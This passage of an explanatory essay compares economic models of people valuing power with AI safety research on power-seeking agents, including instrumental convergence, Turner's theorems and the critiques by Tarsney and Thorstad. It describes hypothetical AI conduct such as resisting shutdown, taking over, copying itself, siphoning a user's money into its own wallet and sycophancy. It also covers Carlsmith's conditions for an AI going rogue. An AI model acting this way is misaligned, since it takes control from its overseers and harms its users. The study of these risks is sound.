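Memories of single events can't show how a promotion affects someone's freedom over several years, but it is easy to recognise cases where power doesn't bring freedom. A chief executive can reorganise a thousand people's work and still not have a free afternoon for months. If she took the job to be free, she may think she hasn't risen far enough and aim for a larger company. She would then keep seeking power that doesn't make her free, as Balleine's rats kept working for sugar water they had not yet learned to dislike.

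## What changes in economic and political models if some people value power itself?

Wherever a taste for power comes from, an economist can add it to a standard model with one extra term. Let *m* be the money a person receives, *P* the amount of power she holds, and *w* what a unit of power is worth to her in dollars. Then

utility = *m* + *wP*

If *w* is zero, this is the ordinary model. When the only issue is who makes a single decision, *P* is 1 if she makes it and 0 if she doesn't, so *w* equals the earlier *d*, the value of being the one who decides. In larger problems the economist has to choose a measure of *P*. Counting subordinates, for example, implies that commanding twenty people is twice as enjoyable as commanding ten, which may well be false.

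### Delegation

*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models how a taste for power affects a firm. Suppose a manager who cares about the firm's profit as if it were her own has to set a price. If she knows the market, she sets the right one. If she doesn't, her guess costs the firm $100 on average. A worker below her always knows the market but ignores how his price affects other departments, which costs the firm $60. An uninformed manager would therefore save the firm $40 by letting him decide. But if deciding is worth $50 to her, she keeps the decision, because she delegates only when the firm's gain exceeds the value she places on deciding.

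In Dessein and Holden's model no contract can force her to delegate, but whoever designs the firm can abolish her post and leave the decision to the worker. If she knows the market 30% of the time, the firm's average losses are:

| Cost of the worker's bias | What the manager does when uninformed | Loss with the manager | Loss without her |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | delegates | 0.7 × $20 = $14 | $20 |
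| $60 | guesses | 0.7 × $100 = $70 | $60 |
| $80 | guesses | 0.7 × $100 = $70 | $80 |

In standard models of delegation, a worker is less likely to get a decision when his interests differ more from the firm's. But in this model, when the cost of his bias rises from $20 to $60, the firm should abolish the manager's post and give him the decision. This is because his greater bias makes her unwilling to delegate, and her guesses do more damage than his decisions would. At $80, his decisions would do more damage than her guesses, so the firm needs her again. If she had no taste for power, she would delegate whenever that was better for the firm, so she could never reduce its profit.

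Dessein and Holden also find that people at the top hoard decisions most, even if they like power no more than anyone else. Suppose a university president can leave an appointment to a dean, who can leave it to a department head, and that an uninformed choice by the president or the dean costs $100. The head always knows the candidates, and her bias costs the dean $20, so an uninformed dean gains $80 by delegating. The dean's bias likewise costs the president $20. But half the time the dean won't know the candidates and will pass the choice to the head, whose priorities are twice as far from the president's as the dean's are. The cost of bias rises with the square of that distance, so the head's choice costs the president $80. Delegating therefore costs the president (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = $50 on average, which saves him $50 compared with making an uninformed choice himself. If each of them values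 deciding at $60, the dean delegates and the president doesn't.

The model therefore predicts that firms will be smaller and have fewer layers where managers like power more. Dessein and Holden think this fits developing economies, where firms tend to be smaller and more centralised. But they have no measure of how much managers there enjoy making decisions, and they accept that the benefit in their model could be tangible. The pattern would be the same whether a manager keeps purchasing decisions because suppliers bribe her or because she likes to see her own decisions carried out.

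### Selling a right and filling a post

A taste for power can also prevent a sale that looks profitable to both sides. Suppose a homeowner has the right to approve any change to her neighbour's fence. The right earns her nothing, and he would pay up to $10 to be rid of it. If she cared only about money, they could agree on any price up to $10. But if deciding about his fence is worth $12 to her, she turns down every offer he is willing to make. An observer who counts only money sees a failed bargain that wasted $10, whereas by the neighbours' own valuations a sale would have lost $2. (Whether society should count her pleasure in controlling his fence as a benefit is a moral question, and the utility function doesn't answer it.)

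The observer could also explain the refusal without mentioning power. Perhaps the seller is holding out because she thinks the buyer would pay $15. In that case she should sell once she is convinced that $10 is his limit.

Suppose two equally able candidates can each earn $60,000 in a job without authority. A management post is otherwise just as pleasant, and its authority is worth $8,000 to Ana and nothing to Bea. Bea won't take the post for less than $60,000, but Ana will take it for anything above $52,000. An employer who offers $55,000 therefore gets Ana, and if other employers do the same, management fills up with people like her. Dessein and Holden describe such a firm as able to "pay with power instead of with cash". But the employer loses more than the $5,000 it saves if Ana keeps decisions that her staff would have made much better. And if people like Ana treat their staff as erratically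 as power-lovers treated strangers in the Power Game, the staff are worse off too.

Higher salaries weaken this sorting, since at $61,000 both women apply. Pay does seem to affect who stays in politics. *Money, Political Ambition, and the Career Decisions of Politicians* uses a statistical model of careers in the United States Congress and concludes that lower pay would shorten those careers and disproportionately drive out skilled politicians, meaning those good at winning elections. The result doesn't show that those who would remain love power, since they might have worse prospects elsewhere or care more about policy.

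### A want that cannot be met for everyone

Economic growth can't give everybody power over everybody else in the way that it can make everybody richer. In *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, Pagano calls power a positional good, meaning that one person can have a positive amount of it only if someone else has a negative amount, as with a master and a servant. Two business partners can each control part of the other's working life, for example if one sets the budgets and the other sets the holidays. But they can't both have the final say over what the other does, because each could then overrule the other's orders.

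People who compete for such a good tend to waste resources. Suppose both partners want to be chair, and the power alone is worth $12,000 to each. If neither campaigns, each has an even chance and can expect $6,000. Either can spend $3,000 on a campaign, which is certain to succeed if the other doesn't campaign. Campaigning raises her expected gain from $6,000 to $9,000 if he doesn't campaign, and from nothing to $3,000 if he does. The same is true for him, so both campaign. Their chances are still even, and each can expect only $3,000 after paying for the campaign. Pagano gives arms races as an example of the same waste.

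Such races also occur among people who don't value power for its own sake. Hobbes's farmer hires armed followers because she fears her neighbour's. A treaty that reliably disarmed both farms would end the race if the two farmers were only afraid of each other, but not if each wanted to rule the other.

### Behaviour that separates the motives

People of both kinds keep decisions, hold on to rights, seek promotion and fight rivals. Their behaviour differs in a few situations where power has lost its usefulness:

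| Situation | Someone who wants power only as a means | Someone who also values it for itself |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent between the options | gives up nothing to decide | pays up to *d* to decide |
| Her other wants are met and secure | stops seeking power | goes on seeking it |
| Someone offers to supply the outcome she would have chosen | hands over the decision for any payment | asks for at least *d* |

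These situations are hard to recognise outside a laboratory. Russell, quoted by Pikulina and Tergiman, expected people with a moderate degree of comfort to pursue power rather than wealth. But a rich woman who keeps seeking power may have expensive plans for her city, or may fear losing what she has. The offer to supply the outcome has to be believable and include everything she would have gained by making the decision herself. For example, a minister whose rival promises to pass her bill unchanged would still lose the credit for it.

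### The price of a controlling block

An investor who buys enough shares to control a company often pays more than the market price for them. The other shareholders receive the same dividends per share, so the extra payment should reflect private benefits of control. Suppose she pays $60 a share for 40% of a company's ten million shares, and the remaining shares trade at $50 once the market knows about the deal. She has paid $40 million extra, which is 8% of the company's $500 million market value.

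Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, used this method on 393 sales in 39 countries. On average, control was worth 14% of a company's equity, and the national figures ran from −4% to +65%. In the 2002 working paper, they accept that some shareholders value being in control for its own sake, but doubt that "the pure pleasure of command" could justify premiums of many millions of dollars. They point to more lucrative benefits, such as having the company overpay slightly for supplies from another firm the controlling shareholder owns, or using what she learns as an executive to invest elsewhere. Because such practices are hard to prove in court, the other shareholders can't claim their share, and economists can't list what the premium pays for.

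The variation between countries suggests that much of the private benefit of control is money. Premiums were lower where the law protected small shareholders, where more people read newspapers and where firms complied with tax law. Tax inspectors can detect an owner selling goods too cheaply to his other company, but they can't stop him from enjoying giving orders. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, studied sales from 1999 to 2007 and found that private benefits had fallen significantly over time. Better oversight could explain that decline more easily than a loss of interest in power.

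Some of the premium may still reflect a taste for power, and Pikulina and Tergiman doubt that even the best institutions could remove that part. It is hard to measure even in countries where oversight is strict and owners can take little money, because control also has drawbacks, such as the risk of keeping a fortune in one company. A premium near zero could mean that the pleasure of command is small or that these drawbacks offset it.

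### The rewards of office

Political careers offer another way to estimate how much money people would give up for power, since many politicians could earn more elsewhere. Diermeier, Keane and Merlo (2005), in *A Political Economy Model of Congressional Careers*, followed 1,899 members of Congress who entered between 1947 and 1993. Those who left for the private sector earned an average of about $253,000 a year in 1995 dollars, roughly twice the average congressional salary. Yet in most election years more than 90% of House members ran for the House again.

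Diermeier and colleagues modelled a politician who decides every two years whether to stay in Congress, based on her pay, her chance of winning and her later job prospects. Money alone could not explain the choices politicians made, so they added non-monetary rewards and estimated the size of each from the data. They estimated that serving is worth over $200,000 a year to a senator beyond her salary, but only $20,000 to $35,000 to a representative.

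A senator has one vote in a hundred and a representative one in 435, so we would expect this gap if politicians had a taste for power. But senators also have more prestige, and the estimated reward combines prestige, perks, influence over policy and any enjoyment of power. Neri and Rommeswinkel suggest that what looks like a desire for power in politics may be a desire for things like status. The labels on the rewards are also not very reliable. For example, the fitted model implies that running for re-election to the House is worth about $229,000 in itself, win or lose. Few members can enjoy campaigning that much, so the figure probably includes other reasons for staying, such as reluctance to start a new career.

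Diermeier and colleagues did separate out one reward, for important legislative achievements such as sponsoring a major law or casting a decisive vote. They estimate that about 27% of members care about these achievements, and that one is worth roughly $350,000 to $400,000 to such a member. Because the estimate covers only members' own achievements, it can't show whether they wanted to be the person who changed the law or just wanted the law, and would have been equally happy if a colleague had sponsored it.

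A change in the law gave 158 House members a last chance in 1992 to keep their unspent campaign funds for personal use, provided they left Congress. According to Diermeier and colleagues, 33 left, with an average of about $307,000. The other 125 ran again and gave up about $235,000 each. These sums are far larger than any in laboratory experiments, but the members who stayed gave up the money for a salary, a staff and a chance to pass laws as well as for power.

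### Selling the dictator's role

People often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern economists call the endowment effect. If it applies to power, those in office will fight harder to stay than equally ambitious outsiders fight to get in. Foster, Nagler and Thornton (2021) tested this with 128 students in Sydney in *Incumbency, Generosity and the Valuation of Power*. In their game, a "dictator" divides a sum of money between herself and a passive receiver. The students practised both roles, then each received one at random and could trade it. Dictators stated the lowest price they would accept for their role, and receivers stated the highest price they would pay to become dictator.

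Asking prices for the role exceeded offers by about four or five Australian dollars, after adjusting for differences between the students. The gap was almost 60 cents smaller for each extra dollar a student had given away in the practice rounds. More generous students offered more for the role but didn't ask more to give it up.

Students who felt more powerful as dictators also offered more for the role, and Foster and colleagues take this as a sign that people value the experience of power intrinsically. But a dictator keeps whatever she doesn't give away, so a selfish student who sells the role is selling the money that comes with it, and a student who felt powerful may have been thinking of that money. An endowment effect doesn't show that people want a thing for its own sake either, since experimenters have found the same effect for mugs and pens. Habits of haggling could also have widened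 the gap between selling and buying prices. The trading price depended on everyone's answers, so sellers might have asked for more than the role was worth to them, and buyers might have offered less, in the hope of a better price.

Most of this problem would disappear if the role being sold were one in which the dictator divides money between two other people and earns the same whatever she decides. If the gap persisted, it would be much better evidence of an endowment effect for power over others.

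### The case for leaving the term out

Many economists would rather not add a term like *wP* to their models. Postlewaite's *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* describes the same reluctance about a related motive, the concern for relative position. Most economists think this concern matters, but models that include it often allow such a wide range of behaviour that they predict little or nothing. A taste for power can be misused in the same way, because an economist can always choose a *w* large enough to explain why a boss refuses to delegate. If she delegates the next day, he can say that she cares less about that decision.

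An alternative is to derive the motive from ordinary wants. Postlewaite, Mailath and Cole do this for status in *Incorporating Concern for Relative Wealth Into Economic Models*. People in their model care about their rank in wealth only because it affects which goods they can get. Such a model can be tested, because it predicts that people will stop caring about rank wherever it stops bringing goods. Explaining power-seeking the same way would require specifying what people get from power, then checking whether they stop seeking it when it no longer brings that.

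The objection is much weaker if economists measure *w* in one setting and use the same value in another. In the earlier example of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal expected $66,000 if she kept authority and $70,000 if she delegated. In the six-country study, people gave up 2.5% of their points on average to decide what strangers earned. The same share of $66,000 is $1,650, which is less than the $4,000 gain from delegating, so an average person should delegate. But those who gave up points for this power gave up 8.2% on average, or roughly $5,400 here, so they should keep the decision. If management jobs attract such people, reluctance to delegate should be more common among managers than in the general population. Nobody knows whether people would give up the same share when thousands of dollars are at stake instead of pennies, but researchers could find out by measuring managers'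 taste for power and then observing what they delegate.

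## Why are artificial agents expected to seek power as a means?

Researchers who worry about power-seeking in artificial intelligence mostly argue that an artificial agent would seek power because power is useful for almost any other goal it might have. They don't assume that the agent values power for its own sake, which amounts to setting *w* to zero in the utility function *m* + *wP*. By an agent they mean roughly a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in the way it expects will best achieve those goals.

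Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include drives to avoid harm and to acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, instrumental convergence, the claim that some means would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His stock example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. A machine built to cure diseases has the same kind of reason. Neither writer said much about power as such, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,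 points out that survival, resources and information all increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. Hobbes had made a similar argument about people.

### How well an agent can do on average

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. The model consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen and an action is a move. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

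A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect the largest total. Later rewards count for less, since each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is. When γ is close to 0, its choices depend almost entirely on the next step.

Let *R*(*s*) be the reward in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the largest total that an agent can collect starting from *s*. Then

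power of *s* = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average is over many different reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. A state's power is therefore how well an agent could expect to do from there before anyone knew what its goal would be.

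Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for ever. The right path leads to a junction, where the agent can choose one of three other end states and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

In the left end state the agent has nothing to choose, so it gets whatever number that state happened to draw, which is 1/2 on average. At the junction it can pick the highest of three numbers. The highest of *n* such draws is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) on average, so

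power of the left end state = 1/2

power of the junction = 3/4

Which path is better depends on the actual rewards and on the agent's patience. Suppose the rewards are 0.7 at the left end state, 0.2 at the junction, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 at the three end states beyond it. If γ is 0.9, going left brings 0.7 × 10 = 7, counting from the next step. Going right brings 0.2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.4, so the agent should go right. If γ is 0.1, going left brings about 0.78 and going right about 0.29, so it should go left.

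For an extremely patient agent, the junction's own reward hardly matters. The agent should head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward, and three of the four are on the right. The right path is therefore best for 3/4 of all reward draws. The junction's power is also 3/4, but it is a different quantity. If the left path led to a choice of two end states, the right path would be best for only 3/5 of the draws, while the junction's power would still be 3/4.

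An agent that goes right in this example doesn't value power for its own sake. When it leaves the junction for an end state, its power falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but it loses nothing it cares about. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language account of the theory, compares such agents to consumers, who earn money to spend it. An agent that valued power for its own sake might prefer to stay at the junction if it could.

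### What holds for most reward functions

The figure of 3/4 depends on drawing every reward from the same distribution. If all the reward is in the left end state, the agent should go left. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. If an assignment makes the left path best for a patient agent, swapping the left end state's reward with that of one particular end state on the right makes the right path best. Each assignment that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so right is best for at least half of all assignments.

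Turner and colleagues proved that similar reasoning works in any finite environment where the options on one path include a copy of the options on the other, provided that the paths don't overlap in certain ways. They conclude that if shutdown is modeled as a single end state, and a machine that keeps running can reach many others, then avoiding shutdown is best for a patient agent under most reward functions. Likewise, a Pac-Man player who touches a ghost is stuck with one "game over" screen and can no longer reach thousands of other outcomes.

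In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the bound for the first paper's main example from at least half to at least three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extended the theory to agents that don't choose optimally, since trained systems rarely do.

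Despite these results, the more powerful position is not always the better goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly, going north is best for a patient agent in only a third of cases. It gives access to an extra end state, but it is a detour for an agent whose best end state is one of the others.

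Turner has since come to doubt that the theory matters in practice. In May 2023 he added a note to his plain-language account, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend. His reason was that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The model treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but developers use rewards to shape a system during training, and the resulting system may pursue a different goal.

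### Power with nobody else in the model

A Markov decision process has only one agent, and any people in it are part of the environment. Turner and colleagues therefore measure power over an environment, like the power of Russell's gardener over her hedge. This is closer to control than to the power over others that the experiments on people tried to isolate. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power takes it from others.

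Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't come at another's expense. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and they are all so meek that if any of them suggested different toppings, the others would agree. Each of them therefore has complete power over the order. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. So an agent that wants power only as a means has a reason to seek power over people if they might stand in its way or if it needs their help.

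### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

Tarsney's results are more general because they don't require the agent to collect rewards over time. He models the agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram of its possible choices and the chance events that may follow them. Each path through the tree ends in one outcome. Any plan the agent follows gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

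To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, it must not rule out any utility function in advance, and it must be practically certain to give the agent some preference among the outcomes. He then asks which of two positions such an agent would choose. The answer depends on what it means for one range of lotteries to be wider than another:

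| A position gives more power if its lotteries | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| include all of the other position's lotteries and more | more likely than the other |
| extend beyond the other position's lotteries in every direction | certain, or as good as certain |
| include all of the other's and more, after relabelling the outcomes | at least as likely as the other |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction, after relabelling | more likely than the other |

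Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. For example, being able to choose between outcomes A and B then counts as the same amount of power as being able to choose between C and D.

The first result in the table holds because an agent that can do everything in one position that it could do in another loses nothing by choosing the first, and may gain. For example, an agent that survives can usually produce the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. The second result implies that any agent with preferences would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

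The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they show when an agent would take risks for power, and that they support more specific claims about survival and information. The bigger limitation, which he also acknowledges, is that real choices rarely add options without removing others. Someone who wins high office, for example, gives up a quiet private life.

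When each position offers something the other lacks, it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the rest at 1/6 each. Its expected utility depends on what kind of goals it has:

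| Agent | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent dislikes only one outcome and wants protection from it, while a hard-to-please agent likes only one outcome and wants the best chance of it. Someone who doesn't know which kind is more common can't predict which position a random agent will choose. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

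Instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for achieving any goal, and a position close to it is almost as good. Most agents would therefore find near-absolute power attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it or expected to lose a lot by seeking it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where even the strongest can't come close to absolute power and seeking power is dangerous.

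### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that justifying fears of catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than the theorems support. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because doing so may conflict with its other goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. And an agent that pursues some power may not pursue so much that it permanently disempowers humanity.

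He makes a similar point about shutdown. An agent that was already trying to disempower humanity would probably resist being switched off, but this doesn't show that it would try to disempower humanity in the first place.

Thorstad also shows how much Turner's argument depends on counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can move freely inside it but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the left path in the earlier example leads to nine such states instead of one, then nine of the 12 end states are on the left, so a patient agent should go left for 3/4 of all reward draws.

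Counting states seems a poor way to predict what a sophisticated agent will choose, because the agent would see that the added harmless states are all much the same. If the theorem were a good guide to behaviour, designers could make agents safe just by adding enough of these states. Rejecting it as a guide also weakens the original argument about shutdown. Tarsney's first two results still hold, because they don't depend on counting outcomes. An agent that can do everything it could do otherwise, and more, is no worse off however finely one divides the outcomes. But resisting shutdown usually has drawbacks, and those results apply only when the extra options come without any.

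Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's rewards reveals much about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers reversed would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to have any of them. He argues that training similarly doesn't assign values to an AI system at random.

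Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, who discusses an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, doesn't claim that real agents will have anything like random goals either, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

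The disagreement is therefore largely about how well training can control an agent's goals, which the theorems don't address. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because language models understand instructions well. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a system can recognise a terrible way of pursuing its goal, but it is weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do when acting in the world instead of answering a question.

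### When power is worth seeking

Carlsmith, a philosopher who has long argued that power-seeking AI could be catastrophic, now thinks some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sets out what would have to be true for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

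First, an AI system would have to make plans, carry them out consistently and consider plans that involve going rogue. It would also have to care at least a little about some outcome in the world, and look far enough ahead for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into other computers and put them to work. Finally, going rogue would have to be its best option overall.

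Carlsmith illustrates this last condition with an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her present life (*satisfaction*), how much she wants the money when she would have to spend it as a fugitive (*ambition*), how much she minds lying and stealing (*inhibition*), and how much she fears getting caught (*failure aversion*). If *p* is her chance of success, a simple way to combine these is to say that she steals if

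*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

Suppose her ambition is 10, her inhibition 2, her failure aversion 6 and her satisfaction 3. Carlsmith assumes an even chance of success, which makes the left side 4 − 3 = 1. That is less than 3, so she keeps her job, although the money would be very useful to her. If her chance of success were 95%, the left side would be 7.6 − 0.3 = 7.3, and she would steal.

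According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments about AI takeover focus on a superintelligent system that is almost certain to succeed. If the system could take over the world easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a method that didn't conflict with its inhibitions. Even a slight use for the power might then be enough to motivate a takeover. He considers this situation disturbingly plausible if AI improves very quickly, but not inevitable, because there would be other powerful AI systems, and people could use some of them to guard against others.

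When power-seeking is less certain to succeed, designers have more ways to prevent it. They can make success harder, give the system a better alternative, or strengthen its inhibitions. A combination may work even if none of these would be enough alone. Carlsmith compares this to crime, which societies discourage both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

These arguments give good reason to think that power is useful for many goals, at least when an agent plans far enough ahead to use it and can get it without giving up too much else. But they take the agent's final goals as given, so they don't show whether power is likely to be one of them. Tarsney sets aside agents that are attracted or averse to seeking power for its own sake, and suggests only that someone who knows nothing about an agent has no reason to think attraction more likely than aversion. Turner's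 model could include an agent with a high reward for staying at the junction, where its options are still open, but the theorems give no reason to expect training to produce one.

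## Could an artificial agent want power for its own sake?

Turner, whose theorems concern power as a means, has also argued that training could turn power into an end. He published the argument on 19 November 2024 as TurnTrout, in a post titled *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. It has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
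3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The systems will complete these tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The parts of the system that training has reinforced will probably put a priority on gaining power for the system's own sake, not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that such a system will probably seek power for itself when it can. The version that TurnTrout posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the last premise and the conclusion only "a decent chance".

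The argument depends on a view of training in which rewards shape a system but need not become what it wants. When an action earns a reward, training adjusts the system to make similar actions more likely. In a note he later added to his account of the theorems, Turner wrote that "Reward chisels circuits into the AI". The system might end up wanting something that regularly accompanied success instead of the reward itself. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, calls this process "intrinsification". Mill gave much the same account of how people come to want money for its own sake.

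In Turner's mild example, an AI system reserves more computing time than it needs, "just in case". It also negotiates too aggressively and moves a little of its user's money into its own Bitcoin wallet. He calls this annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. In the dangerous version, the system copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original, and reasons that this is best for the user. Neither version requires a long-term plan, and the system might even care about people.

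Turner compares this with sycophancy in chatbots. Developers train chatbots to give answers people approve of, and people tend to approve of flattery, so the chatbots learn to echo their users' beliefs. The comparison makes it more plausible that training can strengthen a behaviour nobody asked for. But it doesn't show that a chatbot values agreement for its own sake, because flattery might be a means to approval, or a habit.

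### Which motive does training reinforce?

The premise that many tasks involve gaining power is plausible if power means money, computing time and access to other systems. Fewer tasks require an agent to determine what happens to people. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that an agent would develop a taste for resources and control more directly than the conclusion that it would develop a taste for power over others.

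The last premise is the weakest. Its wording conflates who gets the power with why the system wants it. A system that hoards money to protect its work wants power for itself, but only as a means. A system could also want its user to be powerful and value that as an end.

Turner recognises that reinforcement doesn't settle why the system wants power. A system that wants power for its own sake and one that wants it temporarily to finish a task may take the same actions, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive. This is the same identification problem that arose in the laboratory. Developers who check only what a system did, or how it did it, therefore can't reward one motive without the other. Turner hopes they can instead base rewards partly on what happens inside the system.

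Training could discourage unnecessary power-seeking if seeking power lowered a system's score enough. Suppose a system performs 100 tasks worth one point each and needs extra access to complete 70 of them. If training deducts 0.01 points each time the system gets access, a system that always gets it scores 99 and one that gets it only when necessary scores 99.3, so training would favour the second system only slightly. If the deduction is 0.2 points, the scores are 80 and 86, and training would favour the second system much more strongly.

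In a comment on Turner's post, the pseudonymous writer gwern objected that the supposedly intrinsic drive is an ordinary instrumental one. An agent that has to handle many kinds of tasks should keep some savings and spare computing time, even if it can't say what they are for, just as people buy insurance they will probably never use. Gwern also argued that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. In gwern's example, a muscle may "intrinsically desire" to contract when signaled, but the movement is still a means to something else.

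According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that he was attributing the desire for power to the whole agent. The reinforced circuits have no aims of their own and produce power-seeking without a larger plan that calls for it. This answers the comparison with muscles, but it doesn't rule out the insurance explanation, because an agent can be cautious without making a detailed plan.

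An agent might buy spare computing time as insurance or because it values having it. If it knows the time will expire before it can affect any task, it should stop buying if it only wanted insurance and continue if it values having the time. Habit might also make it continue for a while. To rule that out, researchers could test whether the agent learns a new way to get the useless time, as they have tested whether rats learn a new way to get a signal for food.

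Turner predicted that agents built within three years of his post would be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. He also predicted that they would seek power in unfamiliar situations, but in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan for gaining power. Gwern thought both predictions were already true and that a flexible agent with only instrumental drives would behave the same way. If Gwern is right, the predictions could come true without supporting Turner's explanation over the ordinary instrumental one.

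### Learning to want power from human writing

A language model first learns by predicting text, much of it about winning elections, commanding armies and running companies. Some of the writers and many of their subjects presumably enjoyed power. A model might pick up a taste for power from them, as children can pick up their parents' ambitions.

There is little direct evidence that language models acquire a desire for power from human writing. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, finds that larger models have more similar preferences and suggests that their overlapping training text is a major reason. But developers also train models in similar ways after the models have learned from this text, which could have the same effect. Human writing also contains many warnings about tyrants, and a model can predict what an ambitious senator would say without sharing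 her ambition, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer.

The experiments on people suggest that some agents value power for its own sake, but they don't show how often training would produce such an agent. People may value power this way because of natural selection, or because they have found it useful for years. A language model has neither history, although it may have learned some of the resulting attitudes from text.

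### Building an agent to maximise its influence

Designers could also make power the goal directly. In *Empowerment: A universal agent-centric measure of control* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence that can serve as an agent's objective. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) sets it out,

empowerment = the largest possible value of *I*(*A*; *O*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, and *O* is what the agent observes immediately afterwards. *I*(*A*; *O*) is the amount of information, in bits, that the actions carry about the observation. This amount depends on how often the agent takes each sequence, so the formula uses the frequencies that make it largest.

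If a robot's actions change nothing, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably reach any of *N* situations that it can tell apart, its empowerment is log₂ *N* bits, so a robot in a corridor with doors to four rooms has 2 bits. Unreliable actions lower empowerment. If a robot has two buttons, each meant to produce a different result, and each produces the wrong result a quarter of the time, its empowerment is 0.19 bits, the same figure as in Neri and Rommeswinkel's card example.

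Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain that empowerment covers both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. A robot that can switch on a light it can't see gains no empowerment from the switch. They present empowerment as a utility function that doesn't depend on any particular task. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) compares empowerment with the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's rule, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices".

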